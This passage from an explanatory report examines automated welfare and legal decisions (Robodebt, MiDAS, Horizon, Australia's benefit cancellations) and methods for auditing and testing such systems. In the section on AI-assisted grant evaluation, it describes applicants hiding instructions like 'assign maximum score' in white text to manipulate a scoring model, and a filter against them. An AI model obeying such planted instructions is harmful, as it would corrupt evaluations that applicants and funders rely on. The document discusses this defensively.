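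The programme at the University of Michigan estimates that MiDAS wrongly accused about 40,000 people between 2013 and 2015. The widely quoted 93 per cent error rate comes from an initial state review and applies only to findings that no human had checked (InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*). A fuller review later covered 62,784 cases involving 49,910 people. It reversed 85 per cent of the accusations and led to US$20.8 million in refunds, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017). The 85 per cent may cover only the cases that MiDAS decided alone.

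By either figure, an accusation from MiDAS was far more likely to be false than true. Both percentages are shares of the accusations, not of all unemployment claims, and some of the people the state cleared may still have been overpaid through an honest mistake.

The litigation lasted much longer than the scheme. A union and several claimants sued in federal court and settled in early 2017, when the state agreed to further reversals and refunds. A separate class action, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, began in 2015 and argued that the agency had taken people's property without due process. The state fought it until 2022, when the Michigan Supreme Court held that the plaintiffs could recover damages and the state settled for US$20 million (Michigan Public, 2022). The settlement covered only people from whom the agency had first taken money after a cut-off date. A judge gave it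 final approval in January 2024, more than eight years after the automatic findings stopped.

### The cancelled benefits in Australia

Cancellations under the Targeted Compliance Framework became unlawful on 8 April 2022 because Parliament had changed "must" to "may" in the legislation and nobody had updated the software.

Most recipients of the payment were already below the poverty line. A claimant went through several stages before the program cancelled it. Each missed task without a valid reason earned a demerit, and the fifth demerit led to an interview about whether the person could do the tasks. If officials decided that the person could, the claimant entered a penalty zone. The first failure there cost one week's payment, and the second cost two weeks'. After the third, the program cancelled the payment, and the claimant had to wait four weeks and apply again.

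In April 2021 Services Australia, the agency that ran the payments, asked the employment department what removing "must" would mean, and said it was "critically important" that they meet to discuss it. The department replied that the bill was meant to support existing practice and that it expected no process to change. Commonwealth Ombudsman investigators found no record that Services Australia followed this up. Both agencies interpreted the amendment by what they had intended it to do, but officials have to apply the words Parliament enacted.

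Testing did not reveal the fault either. The department tested new versions of the software against its business rules, the instructions it had written for the programmers. Nobody had changed those instructions, so a program that ignored the new discretion would pass. Services Australia's quality checks looked for decisions that the legislation did not support, but the staff doing them assumed automatic cancellation was lawful.

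Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023, while advising on something else. The department took almost six weeks to ask formally for advice, received a draft in March 2024 and paused the cancellations in July without announcing the pause. The Ombudsman accepted that the position may have been unclear at first, but thought the department should have acted promptly once it had the draft. By carrying on, it left claimants to bear the risk that the cancellations were unlawful.

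The framework also had ordinary programming errors. One, present since 2018, kept people in the penalty zone for too long. The department's IT staff found it in April 2020, but the department did not fix it until August or September 2023. Together with a related fault, it affected 1,165 people. The repairs introduced a new error that imposed 99 wrong penalties on 73 people.

Another fault may have affected far more people than the 964 whose cancellations first drew attention. Claimants whose payments the agency had suspended had four weeks to "reconnect", usually by completing a task, before they lost the payment. The program started counting from the wrong notice, which gave them two days too few. In *Compensation for cancellation of income support payments under the Targeted Compliance Framework*, DEWR accepts that cancellations for failing to reconnect generally came too early between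 December 2020 and the end of 2025. The Antipoverty Centre's *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (2026) reports more than 80,000 cancellations under the reconnection and related rules in a single year before the pause. Many of those claimants might have missed the correct deadline too, so the number who lost money because of the error is unknown.

By October 2025 the government had repaid more than $870,000 to over 600 of the first group (DEWR's *Payment cancellation decisions for persistent mutual obligation failures*). On 26 October 2026 it resumed cancellations for failure to reconnect, and it expects to resume the remaining penalties in early 2027. According to DEWR, the protections Parliament ordered in 2022 for users of digital services were still a draft when cancellations restarted. The Point's *Centrelink penalties resume amid warnings of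 unlawful payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards* (2026) reports that welfare groups had urged the government not to restart cancellations, citing unresolved legal concerns and weak safeguards.

### The four cases compared

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | MiDAS | Targeted Compliance Framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First error | Law: the averaging rule did not fit the statute | Law: all-or-nothing recovery | Procedure: a mismatch could become a fraud finding unseen | Law and program: the statute changed and the code did not |
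| Was the rule lawful? | No | The top administrative court accepted it until 2019 | Penalties for fraud were lawful; taking money without due process was not | Until 8 April 2022 |
| Was the burden of proof reversed? | Yes: people had to disprove the debt | Yes: parents had to prove every payment | Yes: silence could count as fraud | The statute itself required claimants to show an excuse |
| Who warned? | Departmental lawyers in 2014, then tribunal members | The National Ombudsman in 2017 | Claimants and their lawyers, who sued in 2015 | Services Australia queried the wording in 2021; outside lawyers found the fault in 2023 |
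| How long until it stopped? | Over four years | At least five years | 22 months | 27 months, with 45 more cancellations after the pause |

People inside government gave early warnings about the two Australian schemes, but in both cases the agency in charge carried on because it saw the new process as a continuation of the old one. Reversing the burden of proof also made errors harder to see. When people who could not find old payslips gave up and paid, the agency recorded a recovered debt, which looked like success.

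### Was "the algorithm" to blame?

A 2023 AIhub article discussed "the flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt". In RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, the economist Nataliya Ilyushina argued instead that people had misjudged what the machine could do, and that "it is not the machine that failed".

Part of the disagreement is about the word "algorithm". Robodebt's income averaging was an algorithm in the strict sense, a fixed series of steps, and it was certainly flawed. But the steps amounted to a division that a clerk could do on paper. The program was not trained on past cases, and it calculated the averages as its designers intended, so nobody could have repaired Robodebt by fixing a bug. In the British Post Office's Horizon case, by contrast, faulty accounting software itself produced false shortfalls.

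Most of the royal commission's remedies also concern people and procedures. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) makes 57 recommendations, only two of which come from its chapter on automated decision-making. One is for a consistent legal framework, which the government has since proposed to legislate, and the other is for a body to audit automated systems. Many of the rest concern legal advice, the tribunal, the Ombudsman and the treatment of claimants. Several would require officials to tell Cabinet whether a proposal needs a change in the law, and to attach the legal advice.

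Still, the commission called the removal of people from the process "a key factor in the harm it did". Officials had made more limited use of averaging before Robodebt. According to Information Age, automation was meant to let the department open as many cases in a week as it usually did in a year. An officer checking the warehouse worker's file by hand would probably have noticed the date he lost his job. Automated demands also cost so little to issue that the department had little reason to pursue only its strongest cases.

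Imagining each agency applying the same rule without software helps separate the two causes. Robodebt would still have raised unlawful debts, but far fewer of them. In the Netherlands, the families who faced recovery would have owed the same sums, which were impossible to pay. Michigan is the strongest case for blaming automation, because officials would have had to sign each fraud finding and some would surely have hesitated. In the Targeted Compliance Framework, a manual cancellation step might not have helped, because the officers did not know they had any discretion.

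Blaming the algorithm also distracts from the people who introduced it and kept it running. The misfeasance claim in the Robodebt case concerned five senior officials and depended on whether they knew the scheme was unlawful or were reckless about it. Beach thought the main difficulty at trial would have been proving each official's state of mind, and that holding the government liable for them would have been "smooth sailing". The parties settled, so no court decided whether any of the five had committed misfeasance.

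## How can an agency show afterwards which rule it applied?

An agency should be able to show what its program did to a single claim if its audit trail recorded the inputs and the program version at the time. Someone who wasn't involved in the decision can then run the same inputs through the same version and get the same answer. This should be far easier than establishing what officials had known about Robodebt, which took a royal commission and thousands of documents.

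### What to store

Suppose our unemployed claimant has found a few hours' work. Under the simplified rule from the Robodebt example, she receives $600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100. An invented record of one payment might look like this.

| What to store | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Benefit rate for 1–14 June 2026, calculated on 16 June at 10:42 |
| Inputs and their sources | Earnings of $700, from the tax office, retrieved 15 June; single, from question 12 of the claim form |
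| Law | Benefit Act, rate section, as in force on 1 June 2026 |
| Code | Rate calculator, version 8.3 |
| Model | Fraud risk score, version 5: 0.31, below the 0.60 that triggers a check |
| Output | $300 |
| Human changes | 18 June: officer 117 replaced $700 with $300 after seeing payslips, because the tax figure included holiday pay for May; new output $500 |
| Notice | Letter of 18 June giving the rate, the earnings figure and how to ask for a review; copy stored |

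A reviewer can use this record to repeat both calculations, in which earnings of $700 give a benefit of $300 and earnings of $300 give $500. The agency has to copy the tax office's figure into the record rather than link to it, because the tax office may later correct its files. It also has to keep the figure that the officer replaced, so that a tribunal can tell that the program first used the wrong one.

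Agencies can easily overlook the version of the law when they record a decision. If each record of the cancelled Australian benefits had included the current wording of the Act and the date of the program's rule, anyone who compared the two could have seen that the rule was out of date.

A record can contain enough information to replay a decision but too little for a reviewer to judge it. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) gives the example of a payment that scores 0.72 for fraud risk when the threshold for review is 0.75. The payment goes through and turns out to be fraudulent. Replay would confirm the score, but a reviewer also needs to know who chose 0.75, on what grounds, and whether it suited that type of payment. In our claimant's case, replay would confirm that $700 leads to $300, but it would not settle whether the agency should have relied on the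 tax office's figure without asking her first.

Solozobov divides a full record into six groups: the context, the logic, the boundaries with other systems, the quality of the decision, any human override, and the timing. A rule-based system supplies five of the six almost automatically because its rules are already written down. A trained model supplies fewer, and the agency must also store the versions of the model and its data-preparation steps. Where several AI agents delegate work to one another, Solozobov finds that none of the six can be filled in completely. He ranked these systems against his own criteria and did not survey working systems, but the order is plausible. An agency cannot rely on rerunning a language model, so it should store the text the model produced as well as the instructions and the model version.

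### When courts presume that the computer works

An audit trail is of little use to someone who cannot see it. Between 1999 and 2015, courts reportedly convicted more than 900 subpostmasters, the people who run local post offices, of theft, fraud and false accounting, based on evidence from Horizon, the Post Office's faulty accounting software. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reports only 90 convictions in the 11 years before that, most of them after Horizon came into use in 1996. The rise from about eight convictions a year to more than 50 should have made someone question whether subpostmasters had really become so much less honest, but each defendant could see only his or her own accounts.

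Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer-produced document in court in England and Wales to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. Parliament repealed the section on the Law Commission's recommendation. Criminal courts now presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), if the defence can show that the software may have malfunctioned, the prosecution has to prove that it worked.

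Campaigners argue in Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* that, in practice, a defendant can rebut the presumption only with evidence that is unlikely to be available without access to the system. A subpostmaster who disputed a shortfall had no way to search Horizon for the fault that caused it, while the Post Office, which brought many of the prosecutions itself, had access to the system and the money to defend it. Lord Beamish, who has campaigned for the subpostmasters, told the House of Lords that the Post Office had spent more than £100 million of public money on defending Horizon. Courts also have reason to doubt their own computers. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* mentions the cover-up of a bug in the courts service's software that caused evidence to be lost, overwritten or appear lost.

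Restoring section 69 would create its own problems. The Ministry of Justice points out that the old wording could now cover every text message, email and social media post in a criminal case, and that computer evidence is also common in high-volume prosecutions such as driving offences. The ministry would limit any reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of automated fraud detection, and exclude what a device merely records. That distinction is hard to draw, since the ministry would exclude breathalyser readouts even though a breathalyser calculates its reading.

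In *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly*, published by Bentham's Gaze, a group of experts suggests a middle course in which a party whose computer evidence is challenged would have to justify it, using documents that any well-managed system already has. Researchers at Probable Futures, an academic project on AI in law enforcement, want the government to keep reviewing any reform as technology changes, and warn that training judges can be costly. The middle course seems the best of these options because a prosecutor would have nothing extra to do when nobody disputes a text message, and an agency that keeps a proper audit trail would have little. It will work only if the defence can see enough of the records to know whether it has something to challenge.

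Reform has still stalled. The ministry's call for evidence closed in April 2025, and in September 2026 the ministry was still promising on its website to publish a summary of the responses "in due course". In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti moved an amendment to restore section 69 and then withdrew it, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). In March she proposed a narrower test, under which a court could admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Lord Arbuthnot told the House that a minister had written to him about stricter rules abroad. France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols before anyone can rely on their output. He said that criminal justice in such countries had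 "not ground to a halt".

Chakrabarti withdrew the March amendment too, according to the transcript from Parallel Parliament. Arbuthnot had the impression that the minister preferred to change the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts run their cases. The bill has since become the Victims and Courts Act 2026, which UK Parliament (2026) published in May.

Changing the rules may not be enough. Arbuthnot conceded in the same March debate, also transcribed by Parallel Parliament, that this would leave the presumption itself in place. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *Minutes* (2026) for 12 June record no discussion of computer evidence, but they show the committee agreed that its rules could not determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because the common law governs that. The presumption about computers is also common law, so if the same reasoning applies,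 new rules could make prosecutors disclose their records earlier but could not remove the presumption. Elsewhere, Utah adopted a rule on machine-generated evidence in March 2026, according to Utah Courts' *Rules of Evidence* (2026).

Some older cases are also unresolved. Parliament quashed the Horizon convictions en masse in May 2024, but the Post Office is opposing the first appeal over Capture, an earlier accounting program, and the defendant in one Capture case has died. The benefits department prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters over alleged benefit fraud, and campaigners complain that it is slow to review those cases, according to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026).

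### Why publishing the code is not enough

Even a complete public record depends on trust in the agency that keeps it, because the agency could edit the record after a complaint or write the rule after seeing who had applied. In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) describe ways to remove much of this dependence by designing systems that guarantee procedural regularity, which they define by four conditions. The agency applies the same rule to every decision. It fixes the rule before it knows whom the rule will affect. Anyone with the rule and the inputs can reproduce the outcome. If the decision needs random numbers, no interested party can control them.

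Kroll and colleagues argue that publishing the source code, which is many people's first suggestion, is not sufficient. Experts often struggle to predict from code what a program will do. With a trained model, the code may contain only the method of learning, while the rule that decides cases lies in numbers learned from data. An agency may also change its program so often that the published version is out of date before anyone has studied it. Above all, publishing the code cannot prove that the agency ran it on a particular person's case.

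Publication is often harmful as well. If a tax office reveals which entries on a return lead to an audit, people who evade tax will avoid those entries. Checking individual decisions would also require publishing the inputs, which may include someone's income or medical history. Kroll and colleagues therefore look for proofs that work while the rule, the data or both stay secret. If such proofs exist, an agency can show that it applied one rule consistently without publishing its code.

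### Sealing the rule, the inputs and the outcome

The basic tool is the cryptographic commitment, which keeps the agency's rule secret while preventing anyone from swapping it later. Before taking applications, the agency puts its rule in a computer file and generates a long random number, called the opening key. A public mathematical function turns the file and the key into a short code, which the agency publishes somewhere with a reliable date, such as an official gazette. If a court later questions a decision, the agency hands over the file and the key. The court runs the function again and checks whether the result matches the published code.

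The function makes it infeasible to find a different file and key that produce the same code, so the agency cannot replace the rule afterwards. It also prevents anyone from working out the file from the code. Without the random key, someone who wanted to know our claimant's earnings could try every plausible figure until one produced the published code.

The agency makes separate commitments to the inputs and the outcome of each case. If every case refers to the same commitment to the rule, outsiders can see that the agency claims to have used one rule throughout, even though they cannot read the rule.

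Courts could also use commitments for secret orders. A judge who authorises a phone tap usually has to keep the order secret during the investigation. She could publish a commitment to the order on the day she signs it. When the secrecy ends, anyone could check that the order released is the one she signed. A supervising court could also look for unopened commitments to see which old orders were still sealed.

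A commitment does not stop an agency from sealing a meaningless file or claiming to have lost the key. A court would then know that something was wrong but not what, and Kroll and colleagues suggest that the court could punish the agency and assume the worst about the missing file. It would be better for the agency to also provide a zero-knowledge proof, which can show from the start that the sealed rule, applied to the sealed inputs, gives the sealed outcome, without opening any of the three.

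### A small proof, worked through

An agency can prove something about numbers that nobody may see, and a small case can be worked by hand. Under our claimant's benefit rule, for earnings between $100 and $1,300, the earnings plus twice the benefit always equals $1,300. She earns $300 and receives $500, and $300 plus twice $500 is $1,300. The agency can therefore prove that it applied the rule by proving that the two hidden numbers have this relation.

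The method uses a standard scheme called a Pedersen commitment. The amounts here are in hundreds of dollars to keep the figures small, so her earnings are 3, her benefit is 5 and the required total is 13. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by 47. To commit to a number *m*, the agency picks a random key *r* and publishes the remainder of 2^*m* × 3^*r*.

1. For the earnings, the agency picks the key 7. It calculates 2³ × 3⁷ = 17,496, which leaves a remainder of 12, and publishes 12.
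2. For the benefit, it picks the key 6. It calculates 2⁵ × 3⁶ = 23,328, which leaves a remainder of 16, and publishes 16.
3. A checker multiplies the first published number by the square of the second: 12 × 16² = 3,072, which leaves 17. Multiplying powers adds their exponents, so 17 is a commitment to the earnings plus twice the benefit. Its key is 7 + 2 × 6 = 19.
4. The agency reveals only this combined key, 19. The checker calculates 2¹³ × 3¹⁹, using the required total of 13, and again gets a remainder of 17. The numbers match, so the proof succeeds.

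The checker now knows that the hidden numbers satisfy the rule, but not what they are. Earnings of $500 and a benefit of $400 would also satisfy it, and with different keys they would have produced the same published numbers. If the agency had paid the claimant only $400 on earnings of $300, the benefit commitment with the same key would have been 8, the checker's product would have left 16 instead of 17, and the proof would have failed. If the claimant receives the keys 7 and 6, she can confirm that the agency used her real earnings.

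With numbers this small, a dishonest agency could search for a false key that happened to work. Real systems use numbers so large that the search is infeasible. A real proof would also have to show that the earnings fall in the range where the formula holds. The rule in this example is public, as benefit rules usually are. Hiding the rule as well requires a general-purpose proof that can cover any program, which takes much more computing. Kroll and colleagues give no running times and say only that the methods can be inefficient for some applications.

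### What a valid proof leaves open

Robodebt's arithmetic would have passed this check. The scheme credited the warehouse worker with average earnings of $1,000 a fortnight. Under the same rule, that gives a benefit of $150, and twice 150 plus 1,000 is again 1,300. An agency that sealed the averaging rule in advance and applied it to everyone could prove that it had followed the rule in calculating hundreds of thousands of unlawful debts, and the proof would make the scheme look more respectable.

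A proof also cannot show that the inputs are true. If an employer reports the wrong wage, the agency will seal the wrong wage and calculate from it correctly. The claimant is the person most likely to notice the error, so the agency should send her the figure it used in plain language, since most people would not understand a set of cryptographic keys.

Kroll and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They also discuss software verification, which proves mathematically that a program matches its written specification, and note that the specification may still be unlawful or bad policy. Someone with legal authority has to open and read the rule to judge that. The cryptography guarantees that the rule they read is the one the agency used.

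Proofs can show a little more than consistency if the desired property can be stated exactly. A lender could prove that an applicant's credit score would have been the same if her gender had been recorded differently, without revealing how it calculates scores. But this is a narrow idea of fairness, because a score that passes the check might still disadvantage women through another input, such as a career break. People also have to decide which properties the law requires before anyone can prove them.

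### Drawing lots that nobody can fix

Governments use random choice to share out scarce places or pick people for inspection. Random choices are unusually hard to check afterwards because any result could have come up by chance. An official who dislikes the first draw can run the program again, and a computer can try millions of draws in minutes. Insiders have cheated in this or similar ways. For example, an employee of the Multi-State Lottery Association in the United States was convicted of installing software on the computer that drew the numbers and using what it revealed to buy winning tickets.

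Kroll and colleagues first make the draw repeatable. The program takes one random number, called the seed, and calculates all its other "random" choices from it by a fixed method. Anyone who has the seed can replay the whole draw. The fairness of the draw then depends on who chooses the seed.

Suppose six families want one nursery place. The agency secretly picks the number 4 and publishes a commitment to it. A parents' group then announces the number 5. The agency opens its commitment, and the two numbers add up to 9. Counting from family 1 and starting again after family 6, the ninth count lands on family 3, which gets the place. Neither side could steer the result, because each had to choose without knowing the other's number. As long as at least one of them chose at random, every family had the same chance. An agency that dislikes the result could still refuse to open its commitment,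 so the rules should state in advance what happens if it does.

Their main example is the Diversity Visa Lottery, through which the US State Department offered permanent residence to about 50,000 people a year from countries with relatively few recent immigrants. The department grouped applicants into six regions by country of birth, put each group in random order, and took people from the top of each list. It then checked whether the winners were eligible.

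In the 2012 round of the lottery, programming errors and lax management led the department to announce incorrect results. Some people suspected that the government chose the winners, and winners could face reprisals at home because a visa looked like a reward for secretly helping the United States. Publishing the code would not have let anyone verify the results, because the program took its random numbers from the computer's operating system and every rerun gave different winners. Publishing the list of applicants would have exposed people who wanted to keep their applications secret. If the list had used record numbers instead of names, an official could have assigned a winning number to a friend after the draw.

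In the redesign that Kroll and colleagues propose, the department would:

- publish a commitment to its lottery software long before the draw;
- commit to all the applications it had received;
- build the seed from several sources, such as a public ceremony, a number supplied by independent organisations, and a number the department had itself committed to earlier;
- publish the results with a zero-knowledge proof that the sealed software, run on the sealed applications and the seed, produces them.

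An oversight body would then inspect the software privately to check that it follows the statute. A winner could show sceptical neighbours that she had been picked at random, and a loser could confirm that nobody had rerun the draw.

The department could still add fake applications and, if one of them won, give the place to anyone it liked, a gap acknowledged in a footnote. Proving that every sealed application came from a real person is difficult, although research on electronic voting offers some methods. The proposal is also an outline, with the full technical analysis left for elsewhere. Still, lotteries are probably the best use for these tools in government, because the rule is short and public, the applicants need privacy, and outsiders have good reason to suspect cheating.

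### Letting the hardware sign

Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, calls zero-knowledge proofs "computationally prohibitive" when the rule is a language model with billions of learned numbers. He proposes remote attestation instead, in which a computer chip signs a statement of what it ran.

In his example, a research funder uses a language model to score grant proposals before a human panel decides. The funder wants to keep the model and its scoring guide secret so that applicants do not tailor their proposals to the model. Applicants want to know that the funder scored every proposal with the approved version.

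The funder first publishes a signed list of short codes, which work much like commitments. There is one code each for the approved model, the scoring guide, the instructions to the model and the software that runs it. The model runs inside a sealed-off area of a processor, which even the computer's owner should be unable to read or alter. When this area starts up, the processor calculates a code for each item loaded into it and signs the codes with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. An auditor then compares the signed codes with the published list. If the funder has swapped in another model or changed one line of the scoring guide, the codes will not match.

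For each proposal, the system then produces a signed and time-stamped record. It contains the model's output, along with codes for that output, the file the applicant submitted and the cleaned-up text that the model read. An appeal board could use this record to confirm that the funder evaluated the right file with the approved model, and that nobody changed the scores afterwards.

The cleaning step is needed because applicants can hide instructions to the model in a proposal, for example "assign maximum score" in white text on a white page. Software removes hidden content, looks for suspicious phrases and lists its findings in a report kept with the record. Cleaning takes place outside the protected area, so an auditor must also check that the software removed only what it should have. Bicakci accepts that new tricks will get past the cleaning step.

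Bicakci points out that the chip will sign the results even if the approved model is biased or the scoring guide favours a certain style of writing. The method also relies on the chip's manufacturer and on the hardware having no unknown flaws, whereas a zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics. If the funder keeps the list of approved codes itself, it can approve whatever it likes, so Bicakci would prefer an independent body to hold the list.

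The record has two further weaknesses. A language model can give the same proposal different scores on different runs, and the record does not show how many runs there were. An official could score a proposal three times and file the result he preferred with a valid signature, just as he could redraw a lottery. The funder could prevent this by fixing the model's random choices in advance or by having the protected area number every run. The record also leaves out the decision that matters most to the applicant, which is the panel's decision on whether to fund the proposal. The funder stores that decision separately, so the applicant could receive perfect proof of what the model wrote and still not know why the panel turned her down.

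Bicakci did not measure how much the protection slows processing. The delay depends on the model and the length of the documents, and he advises agencies to measure it on their own systems. An agency that isn't ready for special hardware can still publish a commitment to each version of its rules before using it, which takes a few seconds of computing and blocks the simplest way to falsify the record later.

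## How do you test whether a program follows the statute?

An agency can prove that it ran the approved program on every case even if that program doesn't follow the statute. To test whether it does, someone has to compare the program's answers with the answers the statute requires, which are much harder to get.

Mistakes can be expensive. The Canadian government expected its Phoenix payroll system to save $70 million a year. Instead, more than half of civil servants had problems with their pay, and the government faced $2.2 billion in unplanned spending, as Goutagny, Fromherz and Monat report in *CUTECat* (2024). The French army's pay rules included 174 bonuses and supplements. Its payroll system, Louvois, underpaid some military families and overpaid others, who were told years later to repay the excess. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021), in *Catala*, mention paychecks of three cents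 and blame a "complete disconnect" between the military statutes and the contractors who wrote the software.

### The oracle problem

Software testers call a source of correct answers an oracle. The oracle problem is the difficulty of testing a program when nobody can easily say what the correct output is. Anyone can see whether a program has sorted a list of names correctly, but working out the correct answer for each tax calculation takes some legal work. US tax statutes run to about 2,600 pages, and the regulations, rulings and clarifications bring the total to nearly 9,000.

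Experts can work out the correct answers for some test cases by hand, and Goutagny and colleagues report that some public administrations have departments for this. Even a few well-chosen cases can expose a serious omission. Nina Olson, then the US National Taxpayer Advocate, tested free tax programs for 2005 with four fictitious taxpayers, and several never displayed a question about the special relief for victims of Hurricane Katrina. But experts have to redo their answers whenever the law changes, and they may overlook unusual combinations of facts.

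Another approach is to write a second program and compare the two programs' results. Escher and Banovic did this with a Pennsylvania website that tells people whether they qualify for benefits. They wrote their own version from the state's eligibility handbook, ran households based on census data through both, and counted every difference as an error by the website. *Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software* (Tizpaz-Niari, Darian and colleagues, 2022) says that this exposed major errors. But a difference shows only that at least one program is wrong. If the handbook misstates the law, both may give the same wrong answer.

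Testers can also check a program against real records. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) examines rules that determine which Korean firms count as small or medium-sized. One reading of the rules applied new size limits to the accounting period in which they took effect. The records contradicted it, because none of the 44 firms between the old and new limits had changed status in that year's reports. Such records show how people applied the law, so they are good evidence only if those people applied it correctly. Robodebt's records, for example, would have matched its program's output and so could not have revealed its errors.

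An oracle can also go out of date, as the Australian employment department's business rules did when Parliament changed "must" to "may".

### Comparing related cases

Metamorphic testing checks a program without needing the correct answer to each case. The tester runs two or more related cases and compares the results against a metamorphic relation, which is a rule about how the output must change when the input changes in a known way. For example, a blind taxpayer in the United States gets a larger standard deduction, so she should never owe more than a sighted taxpayer in otherwise identical circumstances. A tester can check this without knowing the correct tax for either of them.

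*An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software* (Gogani-Khiabani, Saha and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that shows why the choice of relation matters. A single person pays 10 per cent on the first $11,600 of taxable income and 12 per cent on the next slice. Someone with $20,000 therefore owes $1,160 on the first part and $1,008 on the remaining $8,400, or $2,168 in all. A faulty program that applies a flat 12 per cent would calculate $2,400.

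The table adds a second faulty program, which taxes all income at 12 per cent once income passes $11,600. Gogani-Khiabani and colleagues found that language models made this kind of mistake when asked to write tax software.

| Income | Correct tax | Flat 12% | 12% on everything above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $500 | $600 | $500 |
| $6,000 | $600 | $720 | $600 |
| $11,600 | $1,160 | $1,392 | $1,160 |
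| $11,700 | $1,172 | $1,404 | $1,404 |
| $20,000 | $2,168 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| $21,000 | $2,288 | $2,520 | $2,520 |

An obvious relation is that someone with more income should owe at least as much tax. All three programs satisfy this relation, because the tax rises down every column.

A better test compares the marginal rates (the tax on each extra dollar) in the two brackets. Raising income from $5,000 to $6,000 should add $100 in tax, and raising it from $20,000 to $21,000 should add $120. The tester only needs to know that the second increase must be larger. The flat-rate program fails because it adds $120 both times.

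The other faulty program passes this test, since it adds $100 in the lower bracket and $120 in the upper one. The tester has to compare incomes on either side of the threshold to catch it. An extra $100 of income should never add more than $12 of tax, but this program adds $244 between $11,600 and $11,700.

A program that passes all three tests may still be wrong. None of these relations would reveal that it charged 9 per cent in the lower bracket instead of 10. People can also get the relations wrong. Gogani-Khiabani and colleagues print one formula to reject flat-rate programs, but it compares two slopes inside the 12 per cent bracket, so a program that taxed all income at 12 per cent would satisfy it.

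With one income figure and two rates, calculating $2,168 by hand would be simpler. Relations become more useful as the number of inputs grows, because a computer can generate thousands of related cases and check them all.

A suitable relation would have exposed Robodebt. Under the law, a person's pay in fortnights off benefit should not affect what they were due in fortnights on benefit. Suppose the warehouse worker had earned $2,200 instead of $2,000 in each of his 13 working fortnights. His benefit for the other 13 should stay the same, but income averaging would have raised his supposed debt from $5,850 to $6,500. A tester who knew nothing about averaging could have found this error in minutes if someone had first read the statute and written down the relation.

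### What TENFORTY found

Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues built a tool called TENFORTY and used it to test OpenTaxSolver, a free program for preparing US tax returns. With legal and tax experts, they drew 16 relations from the tax authority's publications. The relations covered age and blindness, credits for low-paid workers, children and education, and itemised deductions. TENFORTY generates a fictional taxpayer, changes selected details, runs each version through the program and checks whether the results satisfy the relation. In 15 minutes it could complete roughly 15,000 to 38,000 tests of one relation.

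The 2018 and 2019 versions of OpenTaxSolver passed every test. The 2020 version violated seven of the 16 relations and the 2021 version violated six.

The most serious faults were missing eligibility checks. For 2020, married couples filing together could not claim the earned income credit for low-paid workers if their income was above $56,844. OpenTaxSolver let couples above that limit benefit from claiming it in all 18,258 tests. Married people who filed separately could not claim the credit at all, but the program failed 82 per cent of the tests of that rule. For 2021 the law changed to let them claim it, and the program then passed without being repaired. The reverse happened to the Australian benefit software.

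Other failures were harder to find. Taxpayers who itemise can deduct only the part of their medical expenses that exceeds 7.5 per cent of their income. The 2020 version broke this rule in 15 of about 36,000 tests and the 2021 version in 5,508 of about 27,000. TENFORTY helps locate such faults by training a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, to separate the failed tests from the passed ones. For medical expenses, the tree showed that failures occurred when the expenses exceeded $13,487 and the taxpayer itemised. A developer can use this condition much more easily than a list of failed tests.

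Passing every test is weaker evidence than the number of tests suggests. TENFORTY treats 90 consecutive passes, all on variations of one invented taxpayer, as very strong evidence that at least 95 per cent of such variations would pass. Those tests could easily miss a fault that affects one case in a hundred, and in a scheme with a million claimants that fault could harm 10,000 people.

Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues justify their method with the doctrine of precedent, under which courts decide similar cases alike. The appeal to precedent seems unnecessary, because their relations come from written eligibility rules and would hold in a country without binding precedent. Their practical reason, that people who rely on a free program may pay for its mistakes, is stronger. The US Tax Court has held that even accidental misuse of tax software is no defence to penalties for an inaccurate return.

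### Writing the law as rules and exceptions

Programmers can also introduce errors when they rearrange the law. Section 121 of the US tax code exempts a person's profit from selling their main home if they owned it and lived in it for two of the previous five years. The next paragraph caps the exemption at $250,000. Later paragraphs raise the cap to $500,000 for some married couples, remove the exemption for anyone who used it in the past two years, and give the higher cap to some surviving spouses.

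A statute usually gives the general rule first and the exceptions afterwards, sometimes in a different act. Programmers often check the special cases first and then apply the general rule to everyone else. This makes it hard for lawyers to match the code to the statute and for programmers to see what to change after an amendment.

Merigoux and colleagues designed Catala, a programming language that keeps the order of the law. The programmer copies each article of the statute into the file and writes its code directly underneath. If article 2 sets a tax rate and article 4 creates an exception, the programmer marks the code for article 4 as an exception and the computer combines the two. Lawyers helped choose Catala's wording, and a lawyer and a programmer are meant to write each passage together. Catala can then translate the result into a common language such as Python, so an agency does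 not have to replace all its other software.

For any rule with exceptions, there are four possible results:

- If no exception applies and the conditions of the general rule hold, the general rule gives the answer.
- If exactly one exception applies, that exception gives the answer.
- If two or more apply and nobody has said which has priority, the program reports a conflict.
- If neither the general rule nor any exception applies, the program reports a gap.

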